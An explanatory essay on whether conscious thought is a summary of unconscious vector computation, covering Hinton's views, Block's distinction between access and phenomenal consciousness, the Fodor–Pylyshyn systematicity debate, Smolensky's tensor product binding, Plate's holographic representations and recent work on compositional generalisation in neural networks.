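# Vectors, Words and Conscious Thought: Is Conscious Thinking a Summary of Unconscious Computation?

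## The claim that conscious thought is a summary

Conscious thought is the part of thinking that people can notice in themselves, put into words and act on deliberately. It seems to run one idea at a time, and much of it seems to come as sentences. A brain, by contrast, has billions of neurons working at the same time, and an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, computes with long lists of numbers. According to the *summary account*, the activity of many units, such as neurons, does the thinking. Most of that activity is unconscious, and conscious thought is a short summary of it.

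A summary can help someone make a decision, as when a manager reads a one-page brief before choosing what to do, or it can report a decision that other people have already made, as when a press office issues a statement. Much of the dispute over the account is about which kind of summary conscious thought resembles.

### Symbols, tokens and vectors

A *symbol* is a discrete item that a system can combine with others by rules that depend on its form. Words and numerals are symbols. The rules of long addition, for example, apply to digits regardless of what the digits count. A *token* is an item, usually a word or part of a word, from the fixed vocabulary that a language model reads and writes.

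A symbol by itself carries no information about what it resembles. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that the only property a symbol has is being the same as or different from another symbol. For example, the symbol "cat" is different from "dog" in the same way that it is different from "car".

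A *vector* is an ordered list of numbers, here the activity levels of many units at one moment. Take a toy network with three units and these patterns of activity:

- cat: (0.9, 0.8, 0.1)
- dog: (0.8, 0.9, 0.2)
- car: (0.1, 0.2, 0.9)

The usual measure of likeness between vectors is *cosine similarity*. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For vectors without negative numbers, it ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same direction). For cat and dog, the products add up to 1.46 and the lengths are about 1.21 and 1.22, which gives a similarity of 0.99. For cat and car, the products add up to 0.34, and the similarity is 0.30. If each word had a unit to itself, with cat as (1, 0, 0), dog as (0, 1, 0) and car as (0, 0, 1), every pair would score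 0, and the vectors would carry no more information about likeness than the symbols do.

The first set of patterns is a small *distributed representation*, a coding in which many units represent each thing and each unit helps represent many things. The first unit is active for both cats and dogs, so its activity alone does not show which animal is meant. In Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, a published conversation, Hinton describes the meaning of "cat" as a large set of active features (animate, hairy, about the size of a breadbox, perhaps domestic) and the meaning of "dog" as another set that overlaps heavily with it. Nobody has to enter the overlap by hand. Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI's Emerging Power* reports Hinton's example of a translation network that learns from text alone to give "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" very similar vectors and "although" a very different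 one.

A *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, takes in tokens, computes with vectors and outputs a token. The program splits the text into tokens and looks each one up in a table that holds a vector, often thousands of numbers long, for every item in the vocabulary. Each token position then has a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer of the network reads from and adds to. Within a layer, a step called attention compares the vector at one position with those at other positions, usually earlier ones, and brings over information from the positions that match. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that this built-in comparison of two vectors makes a big difference to the power of neural networks. Another step transforms the vector at each position separately. Over successive layers, the vector for "bank" can shift towards rivers or money,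 depending on the surrounding words. The vector computed at one layer for one position is an *activation*. After the last layer, the model scores the final vector against every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

The last step discards a good deal of information, as the toy network shows. Suppose its final vector is (2, 1, 0), and it scores each word by multiplying the vector's numbers by the word's corresponding numbers and adding the products. "Cat" gets 2.6, "dog" 2.5 and "car" 0.4. The standard formula raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of about 50, 45 and 5 percent. If the network picks the most likely word, it prints "cat", and someone who reads only the output cannot tell that "dog" was almost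 as likely.

### Which kind of consciousness

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995) that the word "conscious" conflates two things. *Access consciousness* is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. *Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state. One of Block's examples is a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a drill has been pounding outside for some time. Block suggests that the person was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but became access conscious of it only at noon. Not everyone accepts that description, but it illustrates the intended distinction.

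The summary account is primarily about access, meaning how information is selected, reported and used later. Experimenters can study this by asking people questions or watching what they do. Whether the selected information also comes with experience is a separate question, and two people could accept the whole account and still disagree about it. Because the account is restricted in this way, researchers don't have to settle whether a language model has experiences before studying which of its internal states it can report.

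### Four claims and two readings

Stated more exactly, the account consists of four claims.

1. Thinking consists of operations on vectors.
2. Most of this thinking is not consciously accessible.
3. The accessible part is a small, compressed selection.
4. That selection reports the thinking and does not carry it out.

Claims 1 to 3 make up the *weak reading*, on which conscious content is a small selection that later processing uses. Adding claim 4 gives the *strong reading*, on which conscious content is only a report of thinking done elsewhere.

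Mental arithmetic shows the difference between the weak and strong readings. Someone multiplying 27 by 14 may think "270", then "108", then "378", without being able to observe how 270 came to mind. On the weak reading, 270 is still a working part of the calculation, because the person holds on to it and adds 108 to it. On the strong reading, the addition takes place among unconscious vectors, and the conscious "270" is only a report of it. So if a phone call drove the 270 out of the person's mind, the calculation should fail on the weak reading but still produce the answer on the strong one. This test is hard to run cleanly, since a phone call may well disturb the unconscious computation too.

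The claims are also more independent of each other than they look. A person could hold that most thinking is unconscious and deny that it has anything to do with vectors, which was close to the standard view in cognitive science for decades. Conscious content could be tiny and still have large effects, just as a short instruction can redirect a large organisation. A thought can also report the result of one step and be used in the next, as the 270 seems to be. The strong reading therefore needs evidence that conscious thoughts are *only* reports, not just that they are reports.

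### Where the parts come from

Hinton is the best-known source for the claim that thinking consists of operations on vectors. In DeepLearning.ai's *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, he describes a thought as "just a great big vector of neural activity" and says that such vectors cause other vectors. He says early AI researchers saw strings of words going into people and coming out, and wrongly concluded that something like a string of words must lie in between. He compares this to concluding that people understand the layout of a room in pixels because the input is pixels. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who infers the inner format from the input and output, but it doesn't establish what the inner format is. The philosophers' hypothesis of a language of thought, which Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, associate with classical models of the mind, rests on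 other arguments.

Slides by Hinton, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, describe a translation system that converts a sentence into a thought vector, a big pattern of activity independent of any language, and then converts that pattern into a sentence in the target language. According to the slides, people refer to a thought by a string of symbols that causes it or that it causes, and the string is nothing like the thought: "Sentences are not even the shadows of thoughts." Because the slides allow strings of symbols to cause thoughts, an inner sentence may do more than report them, even though the quoted line sounds like the strong reading.

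Hinton has also qualified the picture. In his Turing Award lecture, *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning* (2018), he contrasted internal representations that resemble language with ones that are "nothing at all like language", and told the audience that he was caricaturing both positions. In a later conversation, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he described the view that symbols exist only at the input and output, with nothing but vectors inside, as extreme. He now prefers an intermediate view, in which the network converts each symbol into a rich vector and the vectors interact to predict the vector for the next word. In this view, each symbol still has its own vector and the sequence of symbols stays in place, but all the knowledge lies in the vectors and their interactions. He added that he used to think people did a lot of their thinking without needing language, but has come round to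 the view that natural language is a symbolic language in which people reason.

His remarks about vectors mostly concern the format of thought and say little about consciousness. In the conversation with Mounk, however, he distinguishes effortful, sequential, conscious reasoning from immediate intuition, and argues that the reasoning corrects the intuition. His model is a chess program that makes an initial guess about a move, plays out the consequences, finds that the move keeps losing, and adjusts the network that produced the guess. He thinks people revise their beliefs in much the same way. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that conscious thought only summarizes unconscious computation.

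Paul Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) states the division between conscious and unconscious processing more carefully. Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple units, and Smolensky wanted to specify exactly how it differs from models built from symbols. He distinguished two "virtual machines", or levels of processing that one physical system can support. The *conscious rule interpreter* follows explicit instructions step by step, as a physics novice does with a textbook method. Its programs are linguistic, so different people can share them and check each other's results. The *intuitive processor* handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and nearly all other skilled performance.

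Smolensky rejected the traditional assumption in cognitive science that the intuitive processor also runs on rules and symbols, only unconsciously. He hypothesized that the processor's state at any moment is a vector with one number for each unit, that a differential equation governs how the vector changes, and that the system's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between units. In his account, a conscious concept corresponds to a complex pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

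Smolensky also saw that talk of vectors can be empty. A conventional computer can simulate a network and a network can simulate a conventional computer, so almost any process can be described in numbers. For him, the question was at which level thinking can be described completely and precisely. He thought this was the level of the units, and that descriptions in terms of concepts and rules were approximations, roughly as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. The first claim of the summary account is worth arguing about only if it means something like this.

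In Smolensky's account, conscious rules steer behaviour and help to train the intuition that later replaces them. He sketched how both the conscious rule interpreter and intuition could run on the same network. A learner memorises a rule of the form "if this condition holds, do that", and the network stores the sentence as a pattern of activity. When the condition comes up, part of the pattern is already present, and the connections fill in the rest. The network then interprets the second half of the sentence and carries out the action. This process is slow and handles one rule at a time. But each use of the rule also gradually trains the connections to link situation and action directly, until the response is ready before the rule has had time to appear.

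The same paper contains an early version of the idea that only a coarse selection reaches consciousness. Smolensky proposed that the contents of consciousness reflect only patterns of activity that extend over large regions of the network and stay stable for a relatively long time. On this account, a novice is aware of a rule because it has to stay in place while the network interprets it. An expert's direct route forms no comparably stable pattern, which would explain why skills fade from awareness with practice. Smolensky offered this as a necessary but not sufficient condition. His aim was to formulate the connectionist position, and he thought a serious empirical assessment was at least a decade away. Others reached the idea of a small selection by different routes. Francis Crick and Christof Koch compared consciousness to an executive summary, and Bernard Baars proposed a *global workspace*,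 a store of limited capacity whose contents become available to many specialised processes at once.

Neither Hinton nor Smolensky claims that the conscious selection merely reports unconscious computation. Silver and Mitchell (2023) come closer. They hypothesize that symbols matter to intelligence because they are "characterizations of thought" that let people explain their thinking, not because they are its building blocks. On this view, thinking happens below the level of symbols, and symbols describe it. But the hypothesis is only about symbols, and conscious content may include images and feelings as well as words. Explaining a thought is also a way of using it, since someone who explains a plan aloud may hear the flaw in it and change the plan.

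## Whether thought needs symbols

The first claim of the summary account is that thinking consists of operations on vectors. An older view holds that thinking consists of operations on symbols, most of which are also unconscious. In 1988 two defenders of this older view argued that a network of units can account for thought only by serving as the hardware of a symbol system. If they are right, vectors implement thinking in roughly the way that voltages in a computer implement a spreadsheet.

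### Physical symbol systems and the language of thought

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) gave the symbolic view its most general form. They defined a *physical symbol system* as a machine that contains expressions and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression consists of symbols, which are physical patterns, arranged in some physical relation, such as being next to each other. An expression *designates* an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. All general-purpose computers come close to fitting this definition.

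They hypothesised that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. They offered this as an empirical claim that could be false, and compared it to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells.

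Language models make the "necessary" half of the hypothesis hard to test. A model's input text is a row of stable tokens, and the model can read an instruction there and carry it out. The model and its text together may therefore satisfy the definition even if nothing inside the model does. The hypothesis also doesn't specify which parts of a person's mind would contain the symbols.

The *language of thought* is a more specific proposal about people, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor developed in a 1975 book of that name. *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available* (Kazanina and Poeppel, 2023) traces the idea back to Augustine, Aquinas and William of Ockham. On this hypothesis, the mind stores concepts as symbols and combines them by rules, so anyone who has the concepts John, Mary, run and pinch can form thoughts such as that John runs or that Mary pinched John. The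 language of thought is distinct from English and every other spoken language, and its defenders attribute it to infants who cannot yet talk. Noticing no inner sentences while thinking is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn define a "Classical" model of the mind by two claims. The first is that complex mental representations contain simpler ones as parts, and get their meaning from those parts and how they are arranged. The second is that mental processes respond to that arrangement.

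A classical machine can infer "A" from "A and B" with one rule: whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, write P. The rule works for any P and Q, however long, because P is physically inside the expression. In a simple network, one unit stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and activity in the first causes activity in the second. The network gets the right answer, but going from "C and D" to "C" takes another connection, which the design doesn't guarantee. Although a diagram of the network may label a unit "A and B", the unit itself has no parts corresponding to those in the label.

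Their case against networks as models of the mind then has three premises:

1. Thought is productive and systematic.
2. Explaining this takes representations with parts that recur, and processes that are sensitive to how the parts are arranged.
3. A network either lacks such parts and processes or has them because it implements a symbol system.

They conclude that networks are either a false theory of thinking or a theory of the machinery on which symbols run. *Systematicity redux* likewise argues that a network theory is inadequate if it fails to explain systematicity, and is no alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

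*Productivity* is the capacity to think indefinitely many different thoughts with finite means. Nobody thinks infinitely many thoughts, so the claim is an idealisation, and some network modellers rejected it. David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that people struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although its grammar only applies the same rule twice. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that people do better on such sentences with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that memory is the limit. They add that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about a dog that chased a cat that ate a rat, which is also recursive. But they don't base their argument on productivity, because a network modeller can reject the idealisation.

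*Systematicity*, which needs no idealisation, is the fact that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book, where a traveller can memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They expect animals' thought to be systematic too. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They call this an empirical bet, and they admit that it is uncertain exactly how systematic even natural languages are. Still, the premise is plausible for simple relations such as loving or being larger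 than, and those are enough to raise the problem.

The second premise is that shared parts explain systematicity. If the thoughts "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, a mind that can form one can form the other. The parts must also mean roughly the same thing wherever they occur, a requirement called *compositionality*. "Brown cow" entails "cow" because "cow" keeps its meaning in the phrase, whereas knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean doesn't help anyone understand the idiom "kick the bucket".

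Smolensky denied that parts are so constant. In his 1988 paper he argued that a network's representation of coffee would differ depending on whether one extracted it from "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" or "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, and that this inference is valid only if "slower" means the same thing each time. However, this shows only that the meaning must stay constant enough for the inference, which could be true of a vector that shifts slightly with context.

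The vector reply attacks the third premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed that spreading a representation over many units changes nothing, since a pattern for "A and B" can cover a thousand units and still be a single item without meaningful parts. They are right that it *can* be, but Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that they needed to show that it *must* be. He also pointed out that their argument proves too much. They show that a network with one unit per concept has no compositional meanings, then extend the result to all distributed networks. But everyone agrees that a network can implement a conventional computer, and such a network does have compositional meanings. So the step from single units to distributed patterns must fail for some networks, and their argument gives no reason to think that those are only the networks that implement symbols.

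Chater and Oaksford (1990) disputed the premise's underlying assumption about the field. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, they argued that network researchers had repeatedly tried to represent structure, so structured representation could not be the real point of disagreement.

### How vectors can keep track of who loves whom

Suppose a network has to store the thought that John loves Mary. Let John be the vector (1, 1) and Mary the vector (1, −1). The easiest way to store both is to add them, number by number, which gives (2, 0). Adding them in the other order also gives (2, 0), so the sum records who is involved but not who loves whom.

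Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved this by giving each role a vector as well. Let the lover role be (1, 0) and the loved role (0, 1). John and Mary are the *fillers* of these roles. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. The result is their *tensor product*, written with the sign ⊗. If the filler has *n* numbers and the role has *m*, the product has *n* × *m*. For "John loves Mary":

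- John ⊗ lover = (1×1, 1×0, 1×1, 1×0) = (1, 0, 1, 0)
- Mary ⊗ loved = (1×0, 1×1, −1×0, −1×1) = (0, 1, 0, −1)
- the sum of the two = (1, 1, 1, −1)

For "Mary loves John", Mary ⊗ lover is (1, 0, −1, 0), John ⊗ loved is (0, 1, 0, 1), and the sum is (1, 1, −1, 1). The two thoughts now have different vectors, although they involve the same people and the same roles. (A fuller version would also bind the verb to a role of its own.)

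The network can get the fillers back by what Smolensky calls *unbinding*. If we write the vector for "John loves Mary" as two rows, (1, 1) and (1, −1), the network multiplies each row by the role vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. With the lover role, (1, 0), the first row gives 1×1 + 1×0 = 1 and the second gives 1×1 + (−1)×0 = 1, so the result is (1, 1), the vector for John. With the loved role, (0, 1), the result is (1, −1), the vector for Mary.

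This works because the two role vectors are perpendicular. If they weren't, retrieving one filler would also return part of the other. Suppose the lover role is still (1, 0) but the loved role is (0.6, 0.8). Retrieving the lover now returns John plus 0.6 of Mary, or (1.6, 0.4). The 0.6 is the cosine similarity of the two roles, since both have length 1. The network can remove Mary's part by multiplying with a slightly different vector, (1, −0.75), which gives 1 when applied to the lover role and 0 when applied to the loved role. This returns exactly John, (1, 1). Smolensky proved that such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

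If a structure has more roles than each role vector has numbers, exact recovery is impossible. Smolensky showed that the network degrades gradually instead of failing at once. If the role vectors are random, the leak between any two of them shrinks as the vectors gain more numbers. The number of bindings that fit before the total leak equals the correct signal grows with the square root of the number of numbers in each vector. His formula gives about 13 bindings for role vectors of 100 numbers and about 126 for role vectors of 10,000. This, like superposition, depends on the fact that one space can hold many nearly perpendicular directions.

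The tensor product directly answers the systematicity argument. The vector for John is the same whether he is the agent or the patient, and a network that can bind John to one role and Mary to the other can do the reverse with the same operation. An earlier proposal had separate basic features for "John as agent" and "John as patient". Fodor and Pylyshyn rightly objected that these features are no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle".

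### Keeping the vectors short

Tensor products grow quickly when one thought contains another. If fillers and roles each have 100 numbers, binding a filler to a role produces 10,000 numbers, and binding that result to another role produces a million. A brain or a program that stored "Bill thinks that Mary knows that John left" in this way would soon run out of units.

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, kept the length fixed by using *circular convolution*. It forms the same products as the tensor product but adds them in groups, so two vectors of *n* numbers produce another vector of *n* numbers. If the role is *c* and the filler is *x*, the number at position *j* of the result is the sum of all products *c*ₖ*x*ᵢ for which *k* + *i* equals *j*. Positions are counted from 0, and the count starts again at 0 after *n* − 1.

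For example, binding the filler (3, 0, 1) to the role (1, 2, 0) produces nine products, which are added into three sums, (5, 6, 1). To recover the filler, the network applies a matching operation, *circular correlation*, to the role and the result. This gives (17, 8, 11), which is five times the original filler, (15, 0, 5), plus noise of (2, 8, 6). The noise is unavoidable because the network cannot fully separate the nine products once they have been added into three sums.

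Three numbers are far too few for practical use. Plate's vectors have hundreds or thousands of random numbers, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/*n*. Even then, his formulas imply that the noise in each recovered number is about as large as the number itself. The method still works because the errors in different positions are mostly unrelated, so they largely cancel out when the network compares whole vectors. The recovered vector has a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.7 when one pair is stored and about 0.5 when three are stored. Two unrelated random vectors of 512 numbers typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the right item still stands out. Plate estimated that a vector of this length could comfortably hold three pairs drawn from a stock of 1,024 items.

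The system therefore needs a second component, a *clean-up memory*, which stores every item the system can produce and replaces a noisy vector with the closest one. This let Plate use the vector for "Mark ate the fish" as a filler in the vector for "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" without lengthening either vector. Plate meant the method for small, cohesive chunks and recommended other kinds of memory for long lists. The system can confuse the agent of the object with the object of the agent when a sentence contains another of the same type, because the order of multiplication makes no difference in circular convolution. Plate mentions variants of the operation that avoid this.

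### Whether the parts are really there

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, the reprint of a 1990 article), Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that Smolensky's solution, the tensor product, doesn't work. In a written sentence, the word "John" is physically present whenever the sentence is, and a machine can respond to it. They held that the parts of a tensor product are only "imaginary" and so cannot cause anything, because the total activity of the units is all that is physically present.

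A vector alone doesn't determine what its parts are. In the example above, (1, 1, 1, −1), the first and third numbers are John's vector and the other two are Mary's, so the parts are easy to find, but only because each role used a single unit. If the roles are (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, "John loves Mary" becomes (2, 0, 0, 2), and no pair of units holds Mary's pattern. The same four numbers also result from binding (2, 0) to the role (1, 0) and (0, 2) to the role (0, 1), and neither of those fillers is John's vector or Mary's.

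The best reply is that a process can depend on the parts without isolating them first. With these roles, reversing the sign of the second and fourth numbers turns "John loves Mary", (2, 0, 0, 2), into the correct vector for "Mary loves John", (2, 0, 0, −2). The same operation swaps lover and loved for any two fillers without isolating either. The rest of the network also determines which decomposition matters, since its connections treat (1, 1) and (1, −1) as roles, but not (1, 0) and (0, 1).

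Chalmers showed that a network can learn something similar. He first trained a network to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units. There were 125 sentences of each type, made using five words for each of three positions. He then trained a second network on 75 pairs to turn the compressed active sentence directly into the compressed passive one. When tested on the other 50 active sentences, its outputs all decoded to the correct passive sentence. The reverse transformation worked equally well. A network that had only memorised the training pairs would have done no better than chance on new ones.

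Chalmers's experiment refutes the claim that a network can use structure only if the structure's parts are explicitly present. It is weaker as a model of people. Chalmers pointed out that people can learn the passive without seeing more than half of all possible sentences. The experiment also didn't include harder tests, which put a name in a position where the network has never encountered it or nest clauses to a new depth.

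Chalmers quotes at length a further objection from Fodor and McLaughlin, who say that minds are systematic as a matter of law, not by chance. A researcher can wire a network so that it represents "John loves Mary" if and only if it represents "Mary loves John", but could also wire it so that the first thought comes with a thought about the last of the Mohicans. So the network design permits systematicity without explaining why it always occurs.

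Chalmers replied that a human brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either, yet nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. The task is to explain why normal development leads to systematic brains. A complete network theory would identify the property that makes some networks systematic and then show that learning reliably produces it. He granted that researchers had done only the first part. Hadley, of Simon Fraser University, noted that if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis is correct, existing networks are unlikely to do better than Smolensky's. Classical systems may not meet the demand either, since a conventional computer can store a phrase book as easily as a grammar.

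The exchange did not end in agreement. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended Smolensky's approach as an explanation of systematicity that doesn't implement a classical system. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observed that it was generally unclear whether the networks offered as answers met the challenge. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that their conclusion survives the proposed counterexamples, including those of Smolensky and Chalmers.

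### When a network merely implements symbols

One physical process can have several correct descriptions. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is the VAX, a 1980s computer. At one level it is a network of threshold elements that pass activity to each other, and at another it manipulates symbols. They would say the same of a brain that ran a language of thought on neurons. So finding vectors in a system, even vectors that cause everything it does, doesn't show that vectors are the right level for describing its thinking.

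According to Chalmers, a system implements a classical process if it always unpacks a vector into its parts, applies a rule to them and packs the result back into a vector. The vectors are then only a storage format. A system that transforms the vector directly, as in his experiment, does not implement a classical process.

A second test is whether a description in terms of symbols predicts a network's answers and errors as precisely as a description in terms of vectors does. If so, the network merely implements symbols, in the way that two computers of different makes can run the same program. The program is enough to predict their answers, and the hardware matters only for speed and breakdowns. In the example with overlapping roles, a network that uses the exact unbinding vector always returns John, so "look up the lover" describes it perfectly. A network that uses the role vector itself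 returns John plus 0.6 of Mary, so its chance of confusing the two depends on how similar the roles are, which the symbolic description leaves out.

The second test seems better because it is about what the system does and applies even when nobody can say where one processing step ends. It is also close to Smolensky's position that rules and symbols approximate what the units do. He warned that networks built merely to implement symbols would be faster than symbolic AI and more tolerant of hardware faults, but just as brittle. He thought that symbols often usefully describe the information a mind processes, but that only a few mental operations manipulate symbols serially. He suggested that vector representations of sentences could support the conscious rule interpreter of his 1988 paper, so symbols would describe deliberate thinking better than other kinds of thinking.

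By 1997, Smolensky held that mental representations are vectors that encode classical trees, the branching diagrams in which linguists write sentence structure. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) argued that this still did not explain why thought is systematic. If the trees explain it, the explanation seems to come from the classical theory. If only the vectors have effects, it is hard to see how the trees can explain anything. The precision test partly answers this objection, since an approximate description can be explanatory where it holds, as when engineers explain the behaviour of gases by pressure, although only molecules collide.

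Some systems fall between symbolic and purely graded ones. Plate's clean-up memory replaces a graded vector with one item from a fixed list, as a symbol system would need, but his binding operation works on graded vectors throughout. In *Biological cognition*, Eliasmith proposes that the brain uses *semantic pointers*, compressed vectors that stand for richer information elsewhere. Other processes can pass a semantic pointer around and combine it with others without unpacking it, much as a program uses a file's address. Unlike an address, a semantic pointer keeps part of the content it points to. Because the system computes with these compressed vectors, a representation can be a summary and still take part in thinking. The proposal covers brain activity in general and does not specify which of it is conscious.

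### Recent evidence from brains, concepts and language models

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The Best Game in Town*, defend the language of thought by looking separately for six signs of it: discrete parts, roles that are independent of their fillers, predicate-argument structure, logical operators, usefulness in many kinds of inference, and abstract content. They argue that these signs tend to occur together in visual perception, in infants and animals, and in fast, automatic judgement. If so, much unconscious processing has a symbolic structure, as the older view holds.

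Kazanina and Poeppel respond to the long-standing objection that no one has found symbols in a brain. Their evidence comes from cells that rats use to navigate. A *border cell* fires when the animal is right next to an obstacle, whether the enclosure is square or round, and it also responds to a new wall inside the enclosure. They interpret this firing as the brain's version of a logical predicate, BOUNDARY(x), which is true of some places and false of others. Other cells would supply predicates such as OBJECT(x) and LANDMARK(x).

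The cells show that brains represent abstract categories, but they are less convincing as evidence for symbols, because a network modeller would also expect to find a unit that responds to many different boundaries. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about labels applies here, because the cell's activity need not have parts just because the label "BOUNDARY(x)" does. Kazanina and Poeppel recognise that they must also show how such predicates combine into more complex expressions, and that is the harder half of the task. They don't claim that all thought is spatial or that the language of thought is the only format in the brain.

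In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) argue that concepts are probably vectors because vectors can account for what a theory of concepts has to explain: similarity, features, categories, definitions, relations, and how people make up new categories for a purpose. They cite language models and systems in the tradition of Plate as evidence that vectors can handle structure as well as similarity. They also borrow *Church encoding* from logic, which represents a thing by what it does to other things. For example, "true" can be a function that takes two inputs and returns the first, and "false" a function that returns the second. Neither function resembles truth or falsehood, and their meaning comes from how they behave in combination. In the same way, a vector could count as the concept "and" because of its effects on other vectors.

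This makes the opposition less sharp. Piantadosi and colleagues claim that vectors can support symbolic computation, and a language of thought does not require its symbols to be made of anything in particular. The two sides still disagree about how often the symbolic description is exact.

Experiments on *compositional generalisation* test whether a system can handle new combinations of familiar parts. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Networks that had learned "jump" only on its own almost always failed on "jump twice", although they had seen "twice" with the language's few other verbs, such as "walk" and "run". Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted a very similar failure.

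Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, then trained a standard transformer directly on this skill. Each training exercise used a small invented language with new word meanings, so the network had to infer the meanings from a few examples, rather than memorise them, and apply them to new combinations. People who learned one such language gave the expected answer about 81 percent of the time, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes. On a separate benchmark, it still failed when the correct output was longer than any in its training. The result shows that a network without built-in symbols can become systematic, but not that people become systematic in this way, since no child gets thousands of invented languages to practise on.

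Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that special practice is not always necessary. Ordinary networks learned to handle new combinations when the researchers increased the amount of data and the network's size, provided the training examples covered the space of possible tasks well enough. In the networks that succeeded, a simple linear calculation could recover the parts of the task from the activations, much as unbinding recovers John. This partly provides the account of learning that Chalmers said was missing. The coverage condition matters, though, because Fodor and McLaughlin wanted systematicity to hold whatever the training included.

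Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined a language model's internal processing as it continued patterns such as "the third item repeats the first". They identified three stages. Early attention steps convert the tokens into something like variables, which mark an item's place in the pattern regardless of what the item is. Later steps predict the next variable, and the last steps look up the token it stands for. They tested this by copying activations from one input into another and observing how the answer changed.

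Nobody programmed these stages into the model, and each is an operation on vectors. They also separate roles from fillers, as the language of thought requires. So for tasks like this one, the first claim of the summary account can be true while symbols still give the clearest description of what the vectors do.

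## How distributed representations are in brains and networks

A system that computes with vectors could still give every concept its own unit. The vector would then be little more than a list of symbols, each with a strength. At the other extreme, an observer could learn almost nothing from a single unit without seeing the rest of the pattern. Brains and language models seem to lie somewhere in between, and researchers disagree about where.

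### Local, sparse and fully distributed codes

In a *local* code, each thing activates one unit, and each unit represents one thing. In a *sparse* code, each thing activates a small fraction of the units, and each unit helps represent several things. In a *fully distributed* code, each thing activates a large fraction of the units, often all of them to different degrees, and almost every unit helps represent almost everything.

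The codes differ greatly in capacity. With 100 units that are either on or off, the number of available patterns is:

| Code | Units on for each thing | Patterns available |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 100 |
| Sparse | 5 | about 75 million |
| Fully distributed | 50 | about 10²⁹ |

The extra capacity brings ambiguity when several things are present at once. Suppose a network represents a cup with units 1 and 2, a spoon with 3 and 4, a plate with 1 and 3, and a fork with 2 and 4. A cup and a spoon together switch on the same four units as a plate and a fork. A local code never has this problem, and a sparse code with many units rarely does, because its small patterns seldom overlap.

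### Spread out but still readable

A concept can involve every unit in a network and still be easy to read, as long as it has its own direction in the vector space. Finding that a concept involves many units therefore doesn't show that nobody can read it off the network, though people often treat the two as the same finding.

Suppose a network has two units, and "animal" is the direction (0.6, 0.8) while "large" is the direction (0.8, −0.6). Both units help represent both concepts, so neither unit has a clear label. If the network combines 2 of "animal" with 3 of "large", its activation is (3.6, −0.2). We can read "animal" by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the animal direction and adding the products, which gives 3.6 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 2. The same calculation with the "large" direction gives 3. Both readings are exact because the directions are perpendicular.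 Rotating the axes would turn this into a local code with the same information and the same distances between patterns.

A network can carry information about a feature without having a direction for it. Suppose two units signal danger with (1, 0) or (0, 1) and safety with (0, 0) or (1, 1). No weighted sum of the units is above some threshold for both danger patterns and at or below it for both safety patterns. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold, and (0, 0) requires the threshold to be at least zero, so the sum for (1, 1) would exceed it too. Extracting the information therefore takes a further, nonlinear step.

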